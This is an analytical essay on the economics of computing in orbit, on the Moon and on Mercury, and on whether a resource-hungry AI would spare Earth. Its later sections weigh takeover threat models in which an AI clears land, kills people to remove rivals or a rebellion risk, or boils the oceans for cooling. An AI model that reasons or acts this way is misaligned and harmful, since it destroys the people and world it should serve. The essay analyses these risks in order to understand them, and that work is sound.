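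Google tested its chips for radiation damage with a beam of protons. Over five years in the planned orbit, behind shielding equal to 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip would absorb about 750 rads. Its memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and nothing failed permanently up to 15,000. This margin is encouraging, but it depends on the shielding. With 3.5 millimetres, Turyshev cites a dose of about 5,000 rads in a similar orbit, more than twice the level at which Google's memory showed problems. Ten millimetres of aluminium weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so the chips must be packed tightly to keep the cost of shielding down.

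Radiation also flips bits. Google's results imply about nine undetected errors per chip each year, or about one in three million answers if the chip produces one answer per second. A user could tolerate that rate, but a training run on 100,000 such chips would have about a hundred errors an hour, and one error can spread through the whole model. The study does not establish how well software could catch these errors.

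Repair may matter more than either. Google's technicians replace failed chips by hand on the ground, but for orbit the company proposes launching spares. Turyshev calculates that if a tenth of the satellites fail each year, each unit of computing delivered over five years costs 27% more. Satellites also keep the chips they were launched with, while a ground operator can install better ones in the same building. If chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, the extra cost rises to 93%.

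### Answering questions and training models

Most people who use an AI model send it a little text and get a little back. Turyshev estimates that a one-megawatt satellite with a fast laser link could exchange about 15 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour it uses. If an answer takes a third of a watt-hour and fills 5 kilobytes, a kilowatt-hour produces 15 megabytes of text, about a thousandth of what the link could carry. Van Berkel considers this kind of work promising in orbit as long as each satellite can run the whole model by itself.

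Training a large model is different because thousands of racks have to combine their results after every step. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each linked to its nearest neighbours by lasers, and calculated how much data could pass between the two halves of each network. The figure was 28,800 terabytes per second on the ground, but in orbit it was about 2 if the satellites formed a flat sheet and 10 if they formed a cube. Since the machines complete only about 500,000 operations for each byte that passes between the halves, the satellites would spend most of their time waiting for data, and training would cost at least a hundred times more.

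Google's design aims for links a hundred times faster, with satellites 100 to 200 metres apart. In a laboratory, Google has sent 800 gigabits per second each way, about a twelfth of the target. By van Berkel's formula, the cube would reach at most about a quarter of the ground site's performance at the full target speed. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting the processors half a metre apart on one long satellite and connecting them with copper instead of lasers.

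The machines may be able to share less, though Van Berkel sees no obvious way to do it. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only every few hundred steps. They reported 500 times less communication, though on small models. If this works at the largest scale, the cut through the network would matter much less.

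Turyshev reaches a different view of training because he looks at the link between orbit and the ground. He lists long training runs among the jobs that suit orbit, since an operator can send up the data once and then needs little further contact. Both engineers are right about the link they studied, but a training run needs both links. Turyshev and *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) both find that orbital data centres are not yet competitive for ordinary customers on Earth. The best early use is processing data that originates in space, such as discarding cloudy photographs before a satellite sends the rest to Earth.

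### The Moon, asteroids and Mercury

Launching everything from the Earth means lifting it out of the deepest gravity well of any rocky body in the Solar System. For a body of mass M and radius r, the energy needed to escape from its surface is

energy per kilogram = GM / r

where G is the gravitational constant.

| Body | Escape energy, MJ/kg | Sunlight, W/m² | Mass, kg | Signal to Earth and back |
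|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 63 | 1,361 above the air | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | up to 0.2 seconds |
| Moon | 2.8 | 1,361 | 7.3 × 10²² | 2.6 seconds |
| Main-belt asteroids | 0.13 for Ceres, near zero for small ones | about 190 | 2.4 × 10²¹ in total | 28–62 minutes |
| Mercury | 9.0 | about 9,100 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9–25 minutes |

The 63 megajoules needed to free a kilogram from Earth's gravity is only 17 kilowatt-hours, about a dollar's worth of electricity. Earth's main disadvantage is that launches require rockets, which must carry their own fuel and survive the air. The Moon has no air, so an electric catapult on its surface could throw material straight into space, as the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. In about 47 minutes, a one-kilowatt solar panel there would collect enough energy to launch a kilogram.

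Lunar rock is rich in oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron, which suit panels, radiators and frames, but it has very little carbon or copper. Night on the Moon lasts two weeks, except in a few places near the poles. It would make sense to build the heavy parts there and import the chips, which weigh only grams per kilowatt. Panels and radiators account for 29 of the roughly 40 kilograms in Turyshev's estimate.

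Somebody would first have to build the factory. A 1980 NASA study, which Freitas helped to edit, described a 100-tonne seed factory that could copy itself on the Moon in a year with some imported parts. If the factory and all its copies did this every year for twenty years, together they would weigh about 100 million tonnes. Nobody has built such a factory even on Earth, where engineers could repair it in person.

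Different kinds of asteroid supply metal, carbon and water, and their gravity is so weak that lifting material off them takes almost no energy. Moving it elsewhere can take much more. To head from the middle of the main belt towards the Earth, a cargo must change speed by about 4.8 kilometres per second, which takes 11 megajoules per kilogram, four times the energy needed to leave the Moon. Cargo from some asteroids that pass near the Earth needs far less. A computer that stayed in the belt would avoid the journey, but sunlight there is only a seventh as strong as at the Earth. The whole belt also has only 3% of the Moon's mass.

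Mercury gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth, so a solar panel there produces far more power if it can withstand the heat. Mercury is also largely iron. It is hard to reach because a spacecraft has to lose much of the speed it has from Earth's orbit around the Sun. NASA's MESSENGER probe took more than six years to enter orbit there.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg on how a civilization might send probes to other galaxies, proposes using all of Mercury to build a Dyson swarm that would power the launches. Machines would mine the surface, make solar collectors and put them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors would beam back energy for more mining.

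"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that solar collectors turn a third of the sunlight they receive into usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off Mercury, that half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. On these assumptions, Mercury would be fully dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

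Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at the planet's present distance from the Sun, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, which is more than a thin mirror or film needs. Energy would not be an obstacle at first either, because a square metre of collector in that orbit could gather enough in under three days to lift the material for another. The timetable depends mostly on the five-year wait, and doubling it would lengthen the whole project by about three quarters.

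Heat is a much bigger problem, and none of the four assumptions limits it. Lifting a kilogram takes about 5.4 megajoules, averaged over the whole planet, which is a tenth of the energy used. If the rest went into mining and refining on the surface, each kilogram would leave behind 49 megajoules of heat, more than enough to boil rock. The surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvins to radiate that heat away if most of the planet were removed in four years. The machines would have to do nearly all the refining in space or take far longer.

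Powering an economy would not take the whole planet, though. If the machines kept the surface at 1,000 kelvins and did all their refining there, they could remove about 0.025% of Mercury in thirty years. At 3.9 kilograms per square metre of finished collector, that would be enough to catch half a million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The 31-year timetable for the whole planet is hard to believe, but the claim that a small part of Mercury could support an immense amount of computing would hold even if any one of the assumptions were far off.

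The scheme's hardest requirement is machinery that can work on Mercury for decades without people, mining and refining material and making copies of itself. If such machinery is impossible, the scheme fails even if its calculations are correct.

### What a signal can bring home

A computer on Mercury could not drive a car on Earth or hold a conversation with someone there, because each reply would take between 9 and 25 minutes. From the Moon, the delay would be 2.6 seconds, so conversation would be awkward but workable. Machines on Mercury and Earth also could not train one model together in the usual way, since every step would wait for a signal to travel between the planets. Even within a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a message takes over six minutes to reach the far side.

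A signal delay of a few minutes matters little for jobs that take much longer to compute. A user could ask for a drug design, a proof or a simulation of next century's climate and receive the result a few minutes after the computer finished. Training an AI model would also be practical if all the machines were close together, because the finished model is a file that can be sent to Earth. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data by laser at 25 megabits per second from 226 million kilometres away, slightly more than Mercury's greatest distance from Earth. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take less than four days to arrive.

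Computing therefore suits distant sites far better than most industries do. A steel mill on Mercury would have to ship its steel, and a power plant there would have to beam its energy across the Solar System, but a data centre can send its results home as light signals. An economy made up mostly of AI systems might need to send back even less, since its customers could run at the same site.

The cheapest site depends on what industry is available. The first two rows below are based partly on market prices. In the last two, only the physics has been measured, and the ranking of the sites is a judgement.

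| Stage | Cheapest site | Measured | Estimated or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's industry, launch at about $2,700/kg | Earth, except for data that originates in space | Ground power prices, launch prices, weight of communications satellites | Weight and price of a full orbital data centre |
| Today's industry, launch at $200/kg or less | Earth for training; perhaps orbit for answering questions, where ground power is dear | Chips' tolerance of radiation in a proton beam | Date (2035 at the earliest on the projections above), price of satellites, failure rate |
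| Self-replicating industry on Earth | Earth at first, then orbit as land and cooling run short | Sunlight, energy content of rocket fuel | Speed of copying, launch at around $10/kg |
| Self-replicating industry in space | Mercury or the Moon for bulk computing; Earth and nearby orbits for quick replies | Escape energies, sunlight, masses, signal delays | Whether seed factories work, their cost, Mercury's timetable |

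## When conversion pays and what a cheaper site changes

A site can be the cheapest place for a computer and still not be worth using. Converting the matter there pays only if one more unit of computing is worth more than its full cost, including what the machines doing the work could have earned elsewhere. In symbols, a builder gains by converting when

V > C + h × w

V is the marginal value of the computing, and C is the cost of the materials, energy and equipment the job uses up. The job takes h machine-months, and w is the most a machine could earn per month on another job.

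Suppose a team of robots can set up a batch of computers on bare desert in one month. In a forest the same job takes two months, because the robots have to clear the trees. Either way the computing is worth $10,000 and uses $4,000 of materials. The team earns $6,000 a month in the desert, so it gives up that amount for each month it spends in the forest. The full cost of the forest job is $4,000 + 2 × $6,000 = $16,000, which is more than the computing is worth, so the team leaves the forest alone. Once the desert is full, the team's best other job might earn only $1,000 a month. The full cost of the forest job then falls to $6,000, and the robots clear the trees, even though the forest itself hasn't changed.

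An indifferent AI would give no weight to the loss of the forest. In a market, C would also include the price asked by an owner who could refuse to sell.

As an economy builds more computing, V tends to fall because users meet their most valuable needs first. The machines' other earnings, w, also tend to fall as the best sites fill up. If V falls far enough first, building stops with the forest still standing, but if w falls first, the builders reach the forest. Most of the dispute about whether AI would spare the Earth is about which falls first, though few participants put it that way.

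### How much computing would anyone want?

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman pointed out that machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as the people once employed to do it by hand, but that this arithmetic isn't worth billions of times those people's wages. Arithmetic is useful only alongside other kinds of work, which have not grown nearly as fast. Historically, he said, doubling the amount of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%.

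If revenue grows in proportion to Qᵃ, where Q is the amount of computing, the price per unit is proportional to Qᵃ⁻¹. In the historical pattern, a is one fifth, so each doubling of Q cuts the price by 43%.

| Revenue gained when computing doubles | Value per unit after 10 doublings | After 20 doublings | After 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of a doubling (the past pattern) | 1/256 | 1/65,000 | 1/4 billion |
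| Half a doubling | 1/32 | 1/1,000 | 1/1 million |
| A full doubling | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

People have so far kept building computers as the price of computation has fallen, because chips have become cheaper too. But a chip can never cost less than the energy and machine time needed to make it, so if the price of computation kept falling as it has, builders would eventually stop.

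Shulman thinks that as AI learns to do more of the economy's tasks, doubling computing will go from raising revenue by a fifth of a doubling to raising it by a full doubling or more. An AI that could do any job would be like an extra worker, and twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can produce at least twice as much. Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's mainly because Japan has many times as many people doing similar work.

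That is a good reason to expect strong demand while materials and energy are plentiful, but a weaker guide to what happens when they run short. Japan has few natural resources per person and imports much of its food, fuel and ore. An economy that already used most of the Solar System's sunlight would have nowhere to import from.

Some uses of computing reach sharply diminishing returns much earlier. Shulman guesses that an economy a trillion times larger could forecast local storms only about a week further ahead, because small errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially. His case for strong demand depends instead on AIs repeating ordinary useful work on a larger scale.

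Builders can also get more computing from the same matter. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said that each doubling of research labour had brought four or five doublings of computing. One of those doublings offsets the growing difficulty of the research, and the rest are a gain. While research yields this much, improving chips is usually a better use of effort than converting more matter. This alternative would disappear as chips approached their physical limits.

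Human wants alone would not keep an economy doubling for long. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new kinds of goods and services. An economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in less than four years and a hundredfold in less than seven. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Another answered that people who controlled AI might get into an arms race, or try to remake the world to fit their religion or ideology, and that neither project has a natural limit. The first reader replied that these were special scenarios, not the normal course of an economy.

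Even very generous human demand would use little of the Solar System's matter. If each of eight billion people used Shulman's million watts to run computers in the asteroid belt, where sunlight is weak, the solar collectors would weigh about 5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. This assumes that they weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre and turn a third of the light into electricity. Allowing the same mass for computers, radiators and frames brings the total to 10¹⁵ kilograms, or about one part in 2.4 million of the belt. Demand far beyond this would have to come from rivalry, from people with enormous ambitions, or from AIs pursuing their own goals.

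In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that at least some AIs would always seek more resources. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some start-up would continue. These companies want to sell systems that can cure cancer or ageing, and training an AI on increasingly hard problems tends to make it more persistent. Yudkowsky compares this with Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn although it has no emotions. A version that gave pawns away once a win was certain would be more complicated to build.

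He also gives two more technical reasons. An AI with modest aims might build an ambitious successor, because the successor would achieve those aims too. And if training gave an AI a hundred different desires, it could probably always satisfy at least one of them slightly better by using a little more energy.

The commercial argument gives good reason to expect that some AIs will be persistent at their tasks, but not that they will want all the Sun's light. A company can profit from an AI that works tirelessly on cancer and wants nothing else, though Yudkowsky doubts that companies could reliably train one. The technical reasons are also weaker than they seem. A modest AI would have reason not to build an ambitious successor, because the successor might take what the modest AI already had. And if more energy would satisfy an AI's desire only slightly better, V is only slightly greater than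 zero, and the AI would act on that desire only if the full cost were even smaller.

Competition gives Yudkowsky's conclusion better support. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes two countries of equal size that could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, and within two years the first produces twice as much. By the same arithmetic, if the owners of 99.9% of industry stopped growing and the rest carried on at 0.8 a year, the small group would catch up in less than nine years. Satiation would therefore protect the Earth only if almost every owner were satisfied, or if the satisfied owners could restrain the others.

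### Leaving the Earth or harvesting both

People who hope that AIs will leave us alone often point to how much more there is in space. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015) predicted in *AI's Will Save Us All* that they "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He argued that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He compared their departure with early humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, and asked whether anyone wants to go back. But humans spread across the world without abandoning the Rift Valley, where millions of people live today.

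The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar prediction in a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*. He said that AIs would realise that most resources are in space and very few are in the thin layer where life exists, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. This explains why AIs would go to space, but not why they would leave the Earth's resources untouched.

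In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi starts from the ecological principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limited resource. People and AIs compete for land because farms and solar panels both need it. Bardi thinks the competition will be temporary and that a boundary will form like the treeline on a mountain, above which grass survives because trees cannot grow there. Solar panels do badly in rainforests, monsoon regions and cloudy coastal areas, and at high latitudes. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. He therefore expects AIs with limited minerals to put their panels in deserts and then in space, while keeping some panels and mines on Earth.

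This is an argument from opportunity cost, because minerals used for a panel in a cloudy valley can't be used for one in the Sahara. But the argument holds only while the Sahara has room for more panels. Although trees can't survive above the treeline, a panel in Ireland still produces electricity, just less than one in the Sahara, so panels would spread to worse places once the better ones were full.

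Nate Soares answers all such arguments by saying that an AI "can just harvest both" the Sun and the biosphere, but he compares the biosphere's energy only with the energy needed to collect it. He is right that abundance elsewhere is not enough to protect a resource. People mine iron ore in Australia even though the asteroid belt contains far more iron.

But collecting something takes machines as well as energy, and a machine working at one site can't work at another. In the earlier example, the forest passes Soares's test, since it returns $10,000 of computing for $4,000 of materials. The team would still earn less by going there before the desert was full. "Both" is the right answer only if the AI has machines with no better use.

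That could happen because the better site has run out of matter, sunlight or room, or long before then because the AI can't put more machines to use there. Suppose an AI can build a thousand robots a day but has enough rockets to launch only ten. The other 990 can't do anything useful in orbit, so they will do whatever is most useful to the AI on Earth, and some of them may end up clearing forests. Bulldozers that already exist would also be no use on an asteroid. But if the AI can launch everything it builds, or can switch its factories to making rockets, and if each machine would produce more in space, then every machine it keeps on Earth is a loss and Soares's reply fails.

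Clearing the land would also get rid of people who might build a rival AI, and that benefit could make it worthwhile even when the computing alone would not.

### Using up the asteroid belt

Suppose an industry weighing a million tonnes (10⁹ kilograms) can double every six months on asteroids or every year on Earth, and that moving between them is free. Over ten years, each tonne on the asteroids would become about a million tonnes, and each tonne on Earth about a thousand. An owner who wanted as much industry as possible would keep every machine on the asteroids.

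The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, or 2.4 trillion times the starting mass. The industry uses up the belt after about 41 doublings, which take some twenty years, and only then turns back to the Earth. By that point the industry has a mass of about 4,700 tonnes for every square metre of the Earth's surface, so the planet's living things would soon die.

If demand stops instead at 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly the mass needed to give everyone a million watts of computing, the industry reaches that size after twenty doublings, or about ten years. By then it has used less than a two-millionth of the belt, and it never turns back for more material.

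Finding more matter in space would postpone the return only slightly. Mercury weighs about 140 times as much as the whole belt, but adding it to the supply gives the industry only another three and a half years. A supply a billion times larger than the belt would add just fifteen years, if anything could keep growing at that pace. The size of space therefore matters much less than Tipler and Schmidhuber suggest. In the long run, the Earth's safety depends on demand ceasing to grow, or on someone with the power and the wish to protect it.

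The example ignores several practical problems. Sunlight in the main belt averages about 190 watts per square metre, hardly more than land on Earth receives after allowing for night and clouds. Silicon panels on the ground take around a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an industry powered by similar panels in the belt could not double every six months. It would need much lighter panels, nuclear power or a site closer to the Sun. If making a kilogram of machinery takes 100 megajoules, the final doubling would also need about 8 × 10²¹ watts, some forty thousand times the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. The Sun gives off far more than that, but the collectors would have to cover a vast area.

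Another simplification is to treat all the asteroids' material as usable. This hardly affects the result, because an industry that could use only half the belt would run out of material six months sooner.

Transport makes more difference. Suppose the journey takes two years, and only a tenth of the mass arrives as working machinery because the rest is used for rockets and fuel. After t years, a tonne sent to the asteroids has become 0.1 × 4ᵗ⁻² tonnes, while a tonne kept on Earth has become 2ᵗ. The shipment overtakes the machinery on Earth after 7.3 years. An owner who plans further ahead than that does better to send it, but one who needs to win a war within five years does better to keep it on Earth, where it will grow to 32 tonnes instead of 6.4. Rivalry could therefore lead owners to use the Earth more heavily even when they all know space would be better in the long run.

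### The Earth comes first

The example also starts with a million tonnes of machinery already on the asteroids, but industry would start on Earth, where all the factories, power plants and mines are. A robot built there in the early years could work in a desert or a forest, but there would be no work for it in space. For a time, Earth would be the cheapest site for almost everything, and its fields would compete as sites for industry only with other places on Earth. How long this lasts depends on how quickly automated industry can grow.

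| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, at first | about a year | present-day machinery, run by AI |
| Davidson and Hadshar, later | days or weeks | robots keep getting cheaper to make |
| Binder, existing methods | 9 to 14 months | owners reinvest all output |
| Binder, with consumption | 1.2 to 2.2 years | people consume a large share of output |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | closer to two years than one | present costs of solar and nuclear power |
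| Binder, methods chosen for speed | 4 to 8 months | existing or past technology, used differently |

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates a starting doubling time of about one year in two ways. American manufacturers own buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they add each year. If they produced only more buildings and equipment, their stock would double in about two years, and good management by AI might make this two to four times faster. The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But new factories cost more than space in existing ones, and building quickly costs more than building slowly. Allowing for these extra costs gives one to two years, and cheap AI labour brings the figure back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough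 research note, and one appendix ends with "a few years" instead of one.

They expect growth to speed up because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. They think robots would become half as expensive, and the growth rate would double, after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If this took three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. The total time would approach six years as the doublings continued.

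Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots. That is about a billion times the number built so far, so reaching it would take thirty doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, their estimates imply that the robot population could reach this size in two to ten years.

This calculation extends a trend in manufacturing costs across a billionfold increase, although most such trends are based on much smaller increases. Its fastest doubling times are less than a second. Davidson and Hadshar instead put the fastest plausible doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But these animals don't have to build factories to reproduce, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that one type of machinery that improves slowly could hold back everything else.

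Binder's estimates are better supported. He used US government tables of purchases among about 400 industries and the equipment each industry owns to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and all output went into building more industry. His range of 9 to 14 months for a doubling allows for the cost of robots, poorer ores and construction delays. But it applies to an economy already dominated by construction, machinery and metals. Starting from today's economy, he finds that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

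In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow by using familiar technology differently. It would not need offices, and it would do better with cheap equipment that wore out quickly. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last thirty years, so the machine would hardly matter for almost all of its useful life. Old methods could also return. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which becomes an advantage if robots and computers can replace a worker for about 8% of the wage. Binder calls these effects a grab bag and is less confident in some than in others.

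The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Most economists nevertheless expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He argues that production could still grow a lot even if a few tasks required people. If one task in twenty did, people freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

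One reader of Binder's analysis thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs and that factories can compensate for long delays by expanding sooner, but he acknowledged that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chips with a larger industry. The objection matters more for computing than for industry as a whole, since an economy could double its steel and robots every year while its supply of chips grew more slowly. Another reader pointed out that the four hours of battery storage Binder had assumed for solar power would not provide reliable electricity. Binder agreed and added that more storage could be expensive, so an economy running on sunlight might grow more slowly than he had estimated.

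Someone who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) added a note with a more general criticism. They praised the analysis for showing that such growth is possible, but said it reveals very little about how likely the growth is. The criticism is fair, because Binder calculated a maximum, and the actual pace would depend on what people allowed and how much they wanted to consume. He thinks regulation would slow growth without stopping it, because any country that permitted the robots would soon be far richer than those that refused. A doubling time of one or two years is therefore a reasonable assumption for an economy with fully automated production whose owners want it to grow, but doubling in days or weeks remains speculation.

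Fast growth on Earth would make distant sites less attractive. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, machinery that spent two years travelling to the asteroid belt could have multiplied fivefold had it stayed on Earth. Over a six-year journey to Mercury, it could have multiplied more than a hundredfold. The Moon is only a few days away, so builders in a hurry would probably choose the Earth, nearby orbits and the Moon long before anywhere else.

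This preference would weaken once machines on Earth began to interfere with one another. Shulman expects the planet's limited ability to shed heat to push industry into space. But space industry would have to start small. Suppose it starts at a thousandth of the size of industry on Earth and doubles every six months, while industry on Earth doubles every year. It would catch up in ten years, or in twenty if it started at a millionth of the size. In just over nine years, energy use on Earth would rise from today's level to 10% of the sunlight the planet absorbs. On these assumptions, the worst pressure on land and climate would come before space became the main site.

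After that, the relative value of Earth's matter would fall quickly. If industry on Earth stopped growing once space had caught up, space industry would be about a million times larger than Earth's ten years later, and converting a few thousand more fields would add almost nothing to the total. The fall in value would come too late to save any land that builders had already cleared. Restraint would therefore do the most good in the first decade, when it would also slow growth the most.

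## What it would cost to leave the Earth habitable, and who would pay

A single AI with full control of the Earth would hold back during that first decade only if it wanted to, because nobody could force it. How much it gave up would depend on what it chose to spare. Eight billion people need little matter or energy. Keeping the planet habitable for them would require giving up more, mainly because protecting it takes time.

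### The atoms in eight billion people

Alexey Turchin, who studies ways in which humanity might die out, estimated what human bodies would be worth to an AI that wanted only matter. He assumed that the AI stays in the Solar System, can use any kind of atom and gains equally from every kilogram. He took 7.5 billion people at 70 kilograms each, and put the planets at 2.6 × 10²⁷ kilograms in total:

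share = (7.5 × 10⁹ × 70) / (2.6 × 10²⁷) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

People also need somewhere to live, so he allowed for a space station weighing a thousand times as much as its inhabitants, or 70 tonnes per person. That raises the share to 2 × 10⁻¹³. If the AI needed a billion seconds (about thirty years) to turn all the planets into spaceships, setting aside that much matter would delay it by 0.2 milliseconds.

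Turchin wrote that this delay would shrink the AI's eventual reach by 150 kilometres, but light covers only 60 kilometres in that time. A bigger problem is that Jupiter makes up about 70% of the planets' mass and is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are of little use for building solid structures. The four rocky planets weigh 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms. The station would take about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of that mass, which makes the delay 0.04 seconds. Seventy tonnes per person may also be too little. A space settlement designed for 10,000 people in a 1975 NASA study would have weighed ten million tonnes, nearly all of it radiation shielding. At 1,000 tonnes per person, housing everyone would still delay the AI by less than a second.

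Leaving the Earth intact would mean giving up half the mass of the rocky planets. An AI that never left the Solar System, and had already used up Mercury, Venus and Mars, could double its supply of rock by taking the Earth apart. In the LessWrong discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one commenter compared a spared Earth to a national park, since the planet is a small part of the Solar System. Another replied that the comparison should weight land by how productive it is. That is a good objection if the AI needs rock, but few uses of computing would need nearly that much.

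### Sunlight and the $77

The Earth's share of the Sun's light is far smaller than its share of the rock. Sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius:

share = πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for that light with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for the same fraction of his $170 billion, or $77, which Arnault would refuse to give.

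Critics replied that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one commenter's count. Another commenter proposed a fairer comparison. Suppose Arnault seized your company, which made $77 a year, and built it into one that made $170 billion. You then ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Many people would expect him to agree, because you are asking for something you already had.

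Yudkowsky had already limited his claim to answering people who think the size of the Solar System is enough to protect us. He accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he liked. But if Arnault gave out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that. The comparison succeeds against the argument from size, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to want people to live.

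How much sunlight the AI would give up also depends on how it arranges its collectors. The Sun is wide, so a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 850,000 kilometres across to leave the whole disc visible from Earth. About 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light would pass through, thirty thousand times what the Earth receives. The AI would have to catch the light that missed the Earth with more collectors farther out, or do without it.

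Yudkowsky and Soares point out two more complications in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on their book's website. The gap has to follow the Earth, but collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so they would keep drifting into it. Each might have to turn edge-on as it passed. The swarm's waste heat could also overheat the planet. If a complete swarm radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Without a gap, the Earth would stay warm but dark, and its plants would die. With a gap, the infrared and sunlight together would warm the Earth by almost 50 kelvins before climate feedbacks, so the AI would have to aim its radiators away from the Earth.

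People could survive without natural sunlight if the AI fed them. Yudkowsky and Soares put the need at 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. Even at the 500 watts needed to make a person's food from electricity, the total is only 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect the AI to refuse, unless it cares about those people more than about any other use of the power. They compare this to the fact that you don't keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, even though it would take almost no effort.

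### Why time costs more than atoms

An AI that could reach other galaxies would lose more by waiting than by giving up the Earth's atoms or the sunlight that reaches it. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and that the expansion of space reduces the reachable volume by one part in 5 billion each year. This assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating, as most cosmologists expect. The loss is about three galaxies a year, or roughly 10,000 stars every second, so an AI would lose an Earth's worth of matter in less than a billionth of a second.

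The AI would therefore lose about two stars from Turchin's delay of 0.2 milliseconds, although he guessed more than a thousand. One reader told him that the atoms were irrelevant and that he should estimate how long each way of sparing people would delay the AI. Turchin replied that leaving the Earth untouched might delay it by a year, give or take a factor of ten, and lose it about a billionth of everything it could gain. By Ord's figures, the loss from a one-year delay is a fifth as large.

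The result is similar for an AI that never leaves the Solar System. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so finishing a swarm one year late also loses about one part in five billion of its remaining light. Giving up the Earth's sunlight permanently would lose as much light as finishing the swarm a little over two years late.

This way of measuring delay cost, meaning what an AI loses by slowing its expansion to protect something, goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003) used it to argue that, because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

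A patient AI could reason in the same way, but that would not clearly help people. It would accept a year's delay to lower its chance of failure by one in five billion. It would also kill everyone to lower the chance of a rebellion by that much, if it had no other reason to keep them alive. The delay matters so little that almost any other consideration outweighs it, whether or not that consideration favours people.

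### How long would the delay be?

The delay comes mainly from the limit on how much heat the Earth can shed. Suppose an AI protecting the planet stops when industry on Earth gives off 1% as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, while a careless AI continues until the two are equal. The careless AI could double its industry on Earth about seven more times. It could go further by boiling off the oceans as coolant, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to do. That would absorb about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, enough for roughly another nine doublings if industry doubled every year.

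The protective AI would have to make those seven to sixteen doublings in space instead, so

delay = number of doublings × extra time per doubling in space

If each doubling took a month longer in space, the delay would be between seven and sixteen months. If space industry grew as fast as industry on Earth, there would be hardly any delay beyond the time needed to get started there. Sparing the Earth would also delay the AI less if it could build faster in both places. For example, if industry doubled every week on Earth and every two weeks in space, the delay would be two to four months.

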